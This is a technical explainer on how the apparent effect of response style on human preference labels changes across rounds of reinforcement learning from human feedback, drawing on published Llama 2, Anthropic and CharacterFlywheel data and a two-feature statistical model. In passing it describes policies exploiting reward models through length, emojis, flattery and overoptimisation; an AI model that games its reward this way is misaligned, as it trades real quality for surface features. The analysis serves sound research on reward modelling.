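# Preference data from successive policies: how the relation between style and quality changes across RLHF rounds

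## Preference comparisons, reward models and causal graphs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers use it for goals they cannot write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. They often run it in several rounds, each beginning with new judgements on answers from the newest version of the model. The relationship between style and quality changes as the answers change from round to round. Quality here means the properties the developer wants to reward, such as correctness and following instructions. Style means properties of form that can vary while quality stays fixed, such as length, lists, bold text or a confident tone.

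Style and quality are hard to separate in a single comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the example of a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that its information had a cut-off date and advised the user to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was correct but also much longer and more cautious. Nobody can tell from the label alone which of these properties determined the preference.

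### One round of RLHF

Developers usually start with a language model fine-tuned on example answers. This model is the first policy, where a policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In each round, developers collect comparisons, train a reward model and then optimise the policy.

To collect a comparison, the developer samples two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one. The comparison consists of the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's label. The label is relative. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need not be correct, and both may be wrong.

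The second step turns these labels into a score. A reward model is typically a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Writing y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on each comparison is

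loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the preferred response leads by three points, the loss is about 0.05; if it trails by three, the loss is about 3.05.

These formulas depend only on differences in score, so adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the reward model becomes a logistic regression of the label on the differences between the two responses' features. The regression cannot estimate a weight for a feature on which the responses never differ. If the longer response is always more accurate, by an amount proportional to the difference in length, the regression also cannot separate the effect of length from that of accuracy.

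In the third step the developer changes the policy so that its responses score higher, while a penalty holds it near a reference policy π₀, often the model from which training started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from the new policy π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved: the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those same responses. The constant β sets the price of moving. Developers commonly approach the maximum with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, but the exact solution has a simple form:

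π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Optimisation multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the reward model gives half a point for bullet points. A bulleted answer then becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to an otherwise identical answer without bullets, as it was under π₀. The formula contains the score and not the reasons for it, so a point earned by form moves the policy as far as a point earned by content. (Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, rearranges the same formula to fit the policy straight to the comparisons, without a separate reward model.)

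### Why developers repeat the round

After the third step, the policy produces responses that differ from the ones the annotators judged, so the reward model has to score text of a kind that was rare or absent in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) notes, for instance, that the new responses tend to be longer, and argues for retraining the reward model on the new policy's outputs.

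A reward model that fits the original comparisons perfectly can still misjudge responses from a later policy. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe reward learning as underdetermined because annotators label a minute fraction of all possible prompts and responses, and many scoring functions fit those labels but score other responses differently. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a reward model too simple to represent human preferences exactly. The best fit for such a model favours accuracy on responses common in the training data, and a different fit would be best once the policy changes. RLHF may then miss the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons from the original policy.

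*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) reports that reward models became less accurate when prompts or responses moved away from the training data. Their confidence was well calibrated for responses very unlike the training data but too high for those only moderately unlike it. The next round's policy probably produces moderately different responses, which would make the reward model's errors hard to notice. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, reports that prompts outside the reward model's data often made RLHF unstable or caused training to collapse, so its developers used only prompts from the reward model's preference dataset. Larger reward models handled unfamiliar responses better.

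The KL penalty is meant to limit this damage by keeping the policy where the reward model is still valid, but it is doubtful how much it helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large fixed reward model in place of human judgement and compared the learned reward with this "gold" reward. For a given distance from the starting policy, adding the penalty raised the learned reward but brought no measurable gain in the gold reward. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward rose at first as the policy moved away from its starting point and later declined. Overoptimisation is when the learned reward keeps improving while true quality stalls or falls.

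The other remedy is to collect fresh data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes an iterated procedure in which the policy from the previous round generates the next pairs of responses. These pairs are labelled, a new reward model is trained on the latest comparisons alone or together with older ones, and policy optimisation is run again. Comparisons are called on-policy data if their responses come from the policy now in training or from its latest version. Lambert observes that the term is looser here than in the rest of reinforcement learning, where it refers to the most recent form of the policy at each gradient update.

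*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of whether it helps to keep collecting labels as the policy improves. One model was trained to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset using a reward model fitted only to samples from the original language model. For a second model, the researchers kept collecting labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Annotators preferred the second model 71% of the time. Fresh data made no real difference on two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a positive or a vividly descriptive style. The authors suggest that those tasks may have needed very little data.

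Large developers took up the same approach. Meta (*Llama 2*, 2023) and Anthropic (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022) both gathered new comparisons of outputs from their improved models because they expected the old reward models to fail on those outputs. Lambert writes that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, but that the need for on-policy preference data is "not well documented" and the evidence for it comes largely from developers' reports of their own practice.

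### Causal graphs

Repeating the round keeps the reward model supplied with relevant text, but each round then draws its comparisons from a different source. A causal graph makes it easier to reason about what carries over from one round to the next, because it shows which variables influence which. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. *Causal evidence in health decision making* explains that a missing arrow expresses the assumption that there is no direct influence, and that the graph can include variables nobody has measured.

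A small causal graph for one round has five variables: prompt, policy, quality, style and label. Arrows run from the prompt and the policy to both quality and style, because together they determine how good a response is and what it looks like. Quality and style each have an arrow to the label. Since each label compares two responses, "quality" and "style" refer to the properties of both, and the differences between the two responses matter most.

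The arrow from style to the label represents a direct effect, an influence that does not pass through any other variable in the graph. The direct style effect is how much the preference changes when style changes and quality stays fixed. It is part of the labelling rule, the probability that an annotator prefers one response given the quality and style of both.

Quality and style can be correlated in this graph because they have common causes, even though neither influences the other. The prompt is one common cause, since a hard mathematics question may lead to an answer that is both long and wrong. The policy is another. If all responses in a round come from a single policy, the policy does not vary within the round, but it determines how often good answers are also long. When the developer pools several rounds, the policy varies too, and differences between policies add to the correlation.

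Style is easier to measure than quality, because an analyst can count words automatically, but checking whether thousands of answers are correct takes a lot of work. If the analyst relates preference to length and leaves quality out, quality becomes an omitted variable. It influences the label and is correlated with length, so the slope on length includes some of the effect of quality. This slope is the apparent style effect. It can be large even when annotators do not care about length, and if longer answers tend to be worse, it can be small or negative even when annotators like length.

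Ziegler and colleagues ran into this ambiguity in their summarisation work. Their models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and annotators liked the results. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, which would make it correlate with quality. But some annotators may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case it influenced the label directly. Both accounts fit the fact that annotators often preferred copied summaries, but they lead to different predictions about a summary that copies the wrong sentences.

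Omitted variables can also lie outside the text. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) draw a causal graph of preference labels much like this one and consider annotators who write their own prompts. Medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon and tend to prefer them. Expertise is then a common cause of the answers and the preferences, so a reward model fitted without it may overstate how much everyone else likes jargon. The five-variable graph leaves expertise out, which is safe only if annotators do not differ in this way.

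Analysts can also reasonably draw the causal arrows in different ways. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) treats the intention behind the prompt and a set of context-free "artifacts" as causes of the response, whereas earlier work treated such features as effects of it. The data alone do not determine the graph, so it depends partly on what the analyst believes about how people and models produced the text.

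### Two rounds in one graph

A correlation can change while the causes behind the outcome stay the same. Suppose a café asks customers to taste two cakes, one iced and one plain, and say which they prefer. Customers care only about butter, and they pick the more buttery cake 80% of the time, whether or not it is iced. The first baker ices the best cakes, so the iced cake is the more buttery in 90% of pairs and wins 74% of the tastings (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A second baker uses icing to hide failures, so the iced cake is the more buttery in only 30% of pairs and wins 38%. An observer who recorded only icing and choices might conclude that customers had come to dislike icing, but their tastes have not changed. The causal graph has the same arrows in both periods, from baker to butter and icing and from butter to choice, and only the baker is different.

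In RLHF the policy is the baker, butter is quality and icing is style. The difference is that the customers' choices in the first period help to select the second baker. Set out in order, the influences run as follows:

policy 1 → quality and style 1 → labels 1 → reward model 1 → policy 2 → quality and style 2 → labels 2

Some arrows branch off this line. New prompts influence quality and style in each round, the responses of round 1 go into the reward model along with their labels, and the reference policy influences policy 2 through the KL penalty. In causal graphs of this kind, following the arrows forward must never lead back to the starting point, as *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* explains. In RLHF, labels shape the policy and the policy shapes the labels, so a graph with only one copy of each variable would contain a loop. Giving each round its own copy of every variable removes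 the loop, because round 1 can influence round 2 but not the reverse.

The graph has no arrow directly from the round 1 labels to the round 2 labels. Earlier judgements are assumed to affect later ones only by changing which responses annotators see. This assumption fails if annotators grow used to a style or if the developer rewrites the annotators' instructions in response to the first results.

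Suppose a developer has fitted the five-variable graph to round 1 and estimated how strongly quality and style each influence the label. In round 2, the slope of preference on length is half what it was. The annotators may be applying a different labelling rule, which would be a changed cause. Or the rule may be the same and the new policy may pair length with quality less often, which would be a changed correlation. These call for different responses, but the developer cannot tell them apart from the slope alone. How much the developer can infer about round 2 from a graph fitted to round 1 depends on which parts of the graph the new policy has altered, and on whether round 1 contained the [comparisons needed to estimate the rest].

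## What changed from round to round in published training programmes

A developer would ideally compare two rounds that differ only in their policy to tell whether a correlation or a cause has changed. Training programmes rarely produce such a pair, because developers trying to build a better assistant change the prompts, the annotators and the training method along with the model. Meta and Anthropic have published enough about their programmes to show how many of these changes happened together, but not enough to separate their effects.

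### Llama 2: fourteen batches and five policies

The best-documented case is Meta's *Llama 2*. Annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Meanwhile, Meta trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. It started each tuning iteration by collecting new comparisons of outputs from the latest models, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them.

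Each annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated the chosen one as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The two responses came from different variants of the model, and Meta also varied the temperature, which controls how random the wording is. To check progress, it had both the new version and the previous one answer prompts in the next round of annotation. No batch therefore came from a single policy, and differences between versions could add to any correlation between style and quality within a batch.

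The table shows six of the 14 batches. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per prompt | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 25.2 | 159.3 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 3.9 | 19.6 | 195.5 |
| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 46.7 | 163.1 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 3.6 | 32.9 | 212.1 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 3.8 | 32.2 | 251.1 |
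| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 31.6 | 258.9 |

The average response grew by more than 60%. The obvious explanation is that RLHF made the model wordier, and it may well have done. But the rise was not steady. In batch 5 responses were almost as short as at the start, in the same week that prompts were at their longest. Several other things also changed over the 14 weeks:

- Prompts became harder by design. Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to complex ones that would teach the model new skills. Reward scores fell from batch to batch, which Meta took as a sign that the prompts were indeed getting harder.
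- Meta deliberately collected more conversations with several turns. It gives this as the reason why whole examples, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens. The average number of turns fell before it rose, however, so longer conversations can explain only the later part of that growth.
- Meta recruited more annotators, and those already working became more efficient with practice.
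- The training method changed. Up to RLHF-V4 Meta used only rejection sampling, which means sampling several answers to a prompt and fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward. It then added proximal policy optimisation. After RLHF-V3 turned out worse at rhyming than earlier versions, Meta also began to reuse the best samples from all previous versions.
- The batch statistics combine helpfulness and safety comparisons, for which annotators had different instructions. A shift in the mix could alter the average length by itself.

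A made-up example shows how much the prompts alone could affect response length. Suppose the policy never changed and always used 140 tokens to answer a simple prompt and 300 to answer a complex one. If the share of complex prompts rose from 12% to 74%, the average response would grow from 159 tokens to 258, almost exactly what Meta recorded. The real policy did change, so the prompts cannot be the full explanation, but the batch averages fit it as well as they fit the explanation that the policy became more verbose. To separate the two, Meta would have needed to compare the lengths of every version's answers to the same prompts. The batch table does not match batches to policies, and with 14 batches and five policies, some batches must have shared a policy.

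The share of near ties also rose sharply over time, while the share of pairs with a "significantly better" response fell. Meta attributes this to better models, which made it harder for annotators to choose between two equally good responses. If so, the labelling rule could have stayed the same while the differences in quality shrank. Meta also found that RLHF made answers to the same factual question more alike, even at higher temperatures, but left more variety in creative writing. Near ties may therefore have increased faster on factual prompts.

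Near ties matter because a reward model can hardly predict them. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and only 54.7% of near ties, where guessing would achieve 50%. Average accuracy can therefore fall from one round to the next just because the mix of pairs has changed. If the four ratings were equally common, average accuracy would be 66%. If near ties made up half the data and the other ratings shared the rest equally, it would be 62%. A developer might mistake that drop for a change in the annotators or the reward model.

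When two responses are equally good, style is more likely to decide the label. In Meta's final evaluation of Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT, both models answered some factual questions correctly, and annotators preferred Llama 2-Chat's answers because of their style. The win rate showed no trend with the combined word count of prompt and response, but we can't tell from that combined count whether annotators preferred the longer of two responses.

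### Anthropic's online programme

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Anthropic's programme, which had three stages. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and, at each turn, chose one of two responses to continue the conversation. They picked the more helpful and honest response in helpfulness conversations, and the more harmful one in red-teaming conversations, where they were trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

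| Dataset | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Initial model, trained to act as if it had been shown examples of helpful dialogue | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several samples (usually 16) from the initial model, according to a reward model trained on the base data | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
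| Online | A succession of RLHF policies, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The accuracies come from testing one reward model, trained on all three datasets, on held-out comparisons from each. Anthropic attributes the decline to better responses, which are harder to tell apart. A separate test supports this explanation, because accuracy fell as the researchers raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to meet. They give three reasons, none of which requires a change in what crowdworkers wanted: the differences between good responses are subtler, the training data contained few very good responses, and two responses with high scores tend to have similar scores.

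The task mix is another possible reason. Red-teaming made up almost half of the base data and none of the online data. If the test sets had the same mix, the three accuracies differ in task as well as in policy. Pooling all the comparisons to look for a change in the apparent style effect would have the same problem, because refusals are usually short, and shortness relates differently to the label when crowdworkers are asked to find the more harmful answer.

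Unlike Meta, Anthropic kept a comparison only if the crowdworker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, so the counts in the table leave out the closest pairs. Accuracy declined even without those pairs. The filter also makes the rounds harder to compare, because it probably removed a larger share of the data as responses improved. The discarded pairs are also the ones where a small preference for style could most easily have changed the choice.

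The online dataset also came from several policies, which Anthropic often deployed at the same time. They came from different points in training and different iterations, and some had learned from different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Deploying them together let the researchers compare them directly. It also made the new data more varied, which partly offset RLHF's tendency to narrow a policy's range of responses. The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Anthropic thinks the quality of their work probably improved.

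Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final online models to models trained only on the first two datasets, but the comparison was not quite fair because the online models had about 20% more data and better training settings. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness with two policies. The first used a reward model trained on about 44,000 base comparisons, and the second used one trained on the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from the base, rejection-sampling and online datasets. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

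The experiment rules out the amount of data as the explanation but leaves several others open. The mixture contained responses from better policies, but it also contained a wider range of responses, as well as judgements by a later group of crowdworkers. The prompts for policy training differed too, because each run took some of its prompts from its own comparisons. The result is therefore good evidence for collecting data in rounds as Anthropic did, but weaker evidence that on-policy responses caused the improvement.

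### Style in the public Anthropic data

None of the figures so far relates style to preference within a round. Meta's response lengths are averages over both preferred and rejected responses, and Anthropic's accuracies do not involve any measure of style. Both teams recorded that appearances could influence judgements, but not how this changed over time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. In a separate test, an early reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs, each time preferring a thorough and sophisticated-sounding but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. Such answers may be unlike anything in its training data, which contained only model-written text, whereas Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading answer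 in the worst case.

Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons, so other researchers can check them for style effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest bias towards longer responses in the public data, and finds that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited effect on preference.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a number that allows a rough estimate of the same bias. To test a method for detecting biased labels, the researchers took 20% of a sample of helpfulness comparisons and labelled the longer response as the winner every time. This reversed 6.56% of the labels in the whole sample, or about a third of those in the selected part. If they selected that part at random, crowdworkers had originally preferred the shorter response about a third of the time and the longer one (or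 one of equal length) about two thirds of the time. This is an estimate of the apparent effect of style rather than the direct effect, because it doesn't control for quality.

Neither result compares Anthropic's three stages. Later users of the data often ignore the stages. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for instance, treats "Anthropic Helpful" as a single dataset with 115,396 training comparisons. But the public files identify the online data, and *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* used it separately for a test of sycophancy. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of length preference in each stage, though it would take little work.

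Even that measurement would need careful interpretation, because tasks and crowdworkers changed between stages. Responses also had limited room to grow longer, because Anthropic capped them at 128 tokens while training its online policies. Meta reported an average response length of 88 tokens in the public helpfulness data. A stable length effect in these data would be weak evidence about a programme whose answers can run to several pages.

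### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data, reward models, evaluation prompts and safety policies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example from Meta, which used such a process for the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

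Starting from Llama 3.1, a successor to Llama 2, the team developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch and eight after it. For each new version, annotators ranked alternative responses in conversations gathered from testers and users. The team aimed for engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the product, so quality in this programme differs from the helpfulness that Meta's annotators judged for Llama 2.

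Nie and colleagues publish the accuracy of each reward model on earlier and later batches, which is missing from the two older programmes. The table gives the results for finished conversations, where annotators judged only the last response. Each row shows a reward model trained on all data up to that month.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
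|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each of the first three reward models was 10 to 17 points less accurate on the next batch than on the latest one in its training data. In live conversations, where annotators chatted with the character themselves, accuracy on future batches was 50% to 55%, barely better than guessing. This is direct evidence for the worry that led Meta and Anthropic to collect fresh data.

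A single reward model predicted all four batches about equally well (last row of the table), which suggests that a change in the annotators' labelling rule did not cause this drop. If annotators had reversed their judgements about similar responses, no single set of scores could have fitted both the old and new labels. Nie and colleagues credit the consistency to their annotation guidelines, which they changed as little as possible. The evidence is not conclusive, because a reward model with 70 billion parameters might distinguish responses from different periods and score each period by a different standard.

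A reward model's accuracy can also fall even if the labelling rule stays the same, because the best-fitting model depends on which policy generated its training data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that this affects a model less if it reads both responses together and predicts which one the labeller will prefer. In the ideal case, such a model does not depend on the policy, though with limited data it may still be less reliable on unfamiliar responses.

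Label noise also affects these accuracies. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Training on the unanimous pairs raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on test pairs where all three annotators agreed. When the test used one randomly chosen label per pair, accuracy stayed at 59.0%, so the improvement did not show up on the noisier test. Accuracy could similarly fall between rounds because annotators disagree more about the newer pairs.

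The team also tried to control style directly. It filtered pairs by their differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model would not learn to rely on these features. This narrows the range of differences in the data, leaving less evidence about how annotators would react to large ones. The team also tracked how often features such as emojis and set phrases appeared in preferred and rejected responses. This is close to the measurement missing from the older programmes, but the published trends describe each version's outputs, not the preferences in each batch.

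The average length of those outputs stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens across all 15 versions, with no steady increase, so repeated rounds do not always produce longer answers. However, these were short social chats, and the developers filtered for length and penalised very long responses.

Emoji use, by contrast, jumped in versions 11 and 12, then fell after the team changed both the annotation guidelines and the data mix, so it is unclear which change reduced it. The effect of the emojis on users is also unclear. In trials against the previous version, version 11 raised engagement depth by 18.2%, while version 12 lowered it by 2.9%.

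In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. In a long conversation, the prompt includes responses from an earlier policy, so the simple causal graph of a round needs an arrow from policy to prompt. In Anthropic's interface, the chosen response also became part of the next prompt, which adds an arrow from one label to the next prompt within the same round.

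Anthropic found that such differences between conversations matter. Its reward model predicted larger gains from training than crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the gap arose because the model had scored single replies to old conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held new ones. Meta later trained the same starting model on prompts from either the latest version's conversations or those of earlier versions. The recent prompts led to 10.6% greater depth of engagement and 1.6% greater breadth, which suggests that fresh data can help through its prompts as well as its comparisons.

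### Live feedback and AI labels

Live users provide far more feedback than paid annotators can, but they react for reasons that have little to do with quality. Nie and colleagues found that users often ignored a clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer that followed it. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured wordy responses over clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. Timing therefore affects both the style and the label, so flattery can appear to earn approval that users would have given anyway. The team did not train the policy directly on these signals and used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses.

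Other projects get their labels from AI systems. In *Anyprefer* (2025), a judge model helps the policy produce preference data, the researchers train the policy on the data, and the improved policy and the judge then produce the next set. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model, with two policy updates and one reward model update in each round. It trains the reward model partly on pairs labelled by the original reward model and partly on pairs that compare the policy's responses before and after an update. The policy performed worse when the researchers used either kind of pair alone.

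AI labels remove one of the complications in the older programmes. If a developer uses the same judge with the same instructions in every round, the labelling rule stays constant, so any change in the apparent style effect must come from the prompts and responses. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that AI feedback may inherit the judge's biases, and a judge that favours long answers will reward them in every round. If the developer replaces the judge with a newer model between rounds, the labelling rule may change for every label at once.

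## How optimising a policy changes the correlation between style and quality

A new policy writes different responses, which can change the apparent effect of style even when annotators apply the same labelling rule in every round. A small statistical model of this case shows how large the change can be.

### A model with two features

Every response has a quality score Q and a style score S, which might be the logarithm of its length. Both scores count standard deviations from the first policy's average for the prompt. The model makes four assumptions:

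- Under the first policy, Q and S are independent and follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean 0 and variance 1.
- Annotators compare utilities. With Δ for the difference between the two responses, the utility difference is ΔU = ΔQ + 0.3ΔS, and the annotator prefers the first response with probability σ(ΔU). The direct style effect is therefore 0.3 in every round.
- The reward model gives each response the score r = Q + S, so it values style more than three times as highly as annotators do. The model stipulates this reward and does not derive it from the labels.
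- The developer optimises the policy perfectly, and all prompts behave alike.

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, which removes one source of correlation. If a hard prompt makes every answer longer and worse by the same amount, that shift cancels out of ΔQ and ΔS. The remaining correlation depends on how quality and style vary among answers to a single prompt.

In this model, the apparent style effect is the slope of ΔU on ΔS alone:

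apparent effect = Cov(ΔU, ΔS) / Var(ΔS) = 0.3 + Cov(ΔQ, ΔS) / Var(ΔS)

The first term is a property of the annotators and never changes, while the second depends on the responses. If both responses come from the first policy, ΔQ and ΔS each have variance 2 and their covariance is zero, so the apparent effect equals the direct effect, 0.30.

In practice the analyst sees only labels, not utilities, and a logistic regression of the label on ΔS gives a smaller slope, about 0.22 for these same pairs. The omitted quality difference acts as noise, which makes the label less predictable from style and flattens the logistic curve. The amount of flattening depends on how much quality varies, so logistic slopes from two rounds can differ even when the formula above gives the same answer for both. The other figures below are slopes on the utility scale unless otherwise noted.

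Given enough pairs, a logistic regression on both ΔQ and ΔS would recover the weights 1 and 0.3 from any of the policies in this model. Leaving quality out of the regression causes the problem, which is a simple case of what *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls covariate shift under misspecification.

### Optimisation with a KL penalty

As in the earlier formula, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(r/β). *EXACT* (2026), which presents a way to personalise answers during generation, derives this factor in a few lines. At the maximum, no shift of probability from one response to another can improve the objective, which means that

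r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) = the same constant for every response to x

Solving for π gives the exponential factor. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one maximum. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting.

Because the reward is a sum, the factor splits into exp(Q/β) · exp(S/β), and each feature can be treated separately. For quality, completing the square gives

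exp(−q²/2) · exp(q/β) ∝ exp(−(q − 1/β)²/2)

After optimisation, quality and style are each still normally distributed with the same variance, but with a mean of 1/β. With β = 1, the average response becomes one standard deviation better and one standard deviation more stylised, while the variances stay at 1 and the correlation between quality and style stays at zero. If both responses in each pair come from the new policy, the apparent effect of style on preference is still 0.30.

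The result is different if the developer pairs a response from the new version with one from the old. The new response is on average one unit ahead in both features. Shuffling the order in which the two appear makes the average difference zero, but the gap between the versions now adds to both the covariance and the variance:

Cov(ΔQ, ΔS) = 1 × 1 = 1 and Var(ΔS) = 2 + 1² = 3

The correlation is 1/3, so the apparent effect is 0.3 + 1/3, or about 0.63, more than twice the direct effect of 0.3. Annotators choose the longer response more often than their preference for length explains, because a longer response is more likely to have come from the new version, which writes better responses. The logistic slope on style also roughly doubles, from 0.22 to a little under 0.5.

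For other values of β, the apparent effect in these pairs is 0.3 + d²/(2 + d²), where d = 1/β. It is 0.41 when β is 2 and 0.97 when β is 0.5. A dataset in which half the pairs cross versions and half come from the new version alone has an apparent effect of 0.50. Such mixtures are normal. Meta's batches combined versions of Llama 2, and the two responses in Anthropic's interface could come from one model or two, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

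An analyst who knows which version wrote each response can remove this part of the correlation. If the analyst takes every difference as new minus old and includes an intercept in the regression, the intercept absorbs the average gap between the versions. The slope on the utility scale then returns to 0.30. Bradley–Terry reward models have no such intercept, because they must give a response the same score whichever version wrote it.

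The size and sign of the change also depend on the reward. The table shows the apparent effect in pairs of one old and one new response, with β = 1.

| Reward used to optimise the policy | Shift in average quality | Shift in average style | Apparent style effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q + S | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Q + 0.3S, the annotators' own utility | 1 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Q − S | 1 | −1 | −0.03 |

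The second row shows that even a perfectly accurate reward model raises the apparent effect. In the last row, the developer has penalised style, so the new version writes better and plainer answers. Annotators who like style then appear slightly averse to it.

Style can also increase when the reward doesn't depend on it. Under exponential tilting, as 1/β increases, the average of any feature changes at a rate equal to the feature's covariance with the reward. If quality and style had started with a correlation of 0.5, optimising for quality alone with β = 1 would have raised average style by half a standard deviation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

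### How closely real training fits the tilted policy

Some evidence from Anthropic's programme agrees with the two-feature model. With the reward Q + S, tilting raises the average reward by 2/β at a KL divergence of 1/β², so the gain in reward is proportional to the square root of the divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a roughly linear relation between reward and the square root of the divergence for much of RLHF training. However, the researchers also explain that almost any small change to a policy would produce this relation, because the divergence grows with the square of the change while the reward grows linearly. They note that choosing the best of several samples gives similar curves. A developer therefore cannot use the relation to tell whether the spread of responses has stayed constant.

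The same work describes the outputs of models trained by reinforcement learning as typically much narrower, with lower entropy, than before that training. Tilting in the two-feature model would leave entropy unchanged, because the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variances and covariances, which tilting doesn't alter. The narrowing could have happened in other properties of the text, but it is a reason to doubt that the variances of quality and style stay fixed, as they do in the model.

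Anthropic also used a KL coefficient of only 0.001. In the two-feature model, full optimisation at that value would move average quality and style by 1,000 standard deviations each. Training stops long before that point, and Anthropic thinks the penalty had little effect for most of training. For runs like these, β in the model is better read as a measure of how far the policy has moved than as the coefficient the developer chose. Even then, a policy stopped early may not have the same form as an exact optimum.

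### Imitating the best of several samples

Rejection sampling, which Meta used for Llama 2, trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring of n responses to each prompt. If the imitation is perfect, the new policy's responses have the same distribution as the selected responses. Quality and style become negatively correlated in the responses of this best-of-n policy.

The calculation is easier in two new coordinates, A = (Q + S)/√2 and B = (Q − S)/√2. Under the first policy both are independent normal variables with variance 1. The reward depends only on A, so selection replaces A with the largest of n draws and leaves B alone. The largest of several draws varies less than a single draw does. Calling its variance v and converting back gives, for each response,

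Var(Q) = Var(S) = (v + 1)/2 and Cov(Q, S) = (v − 1)/2

The factors of one half cancel in the ratio, so for two responses from the new policy

apparent effect = 0.3 + (v − 1)/(v + 1)

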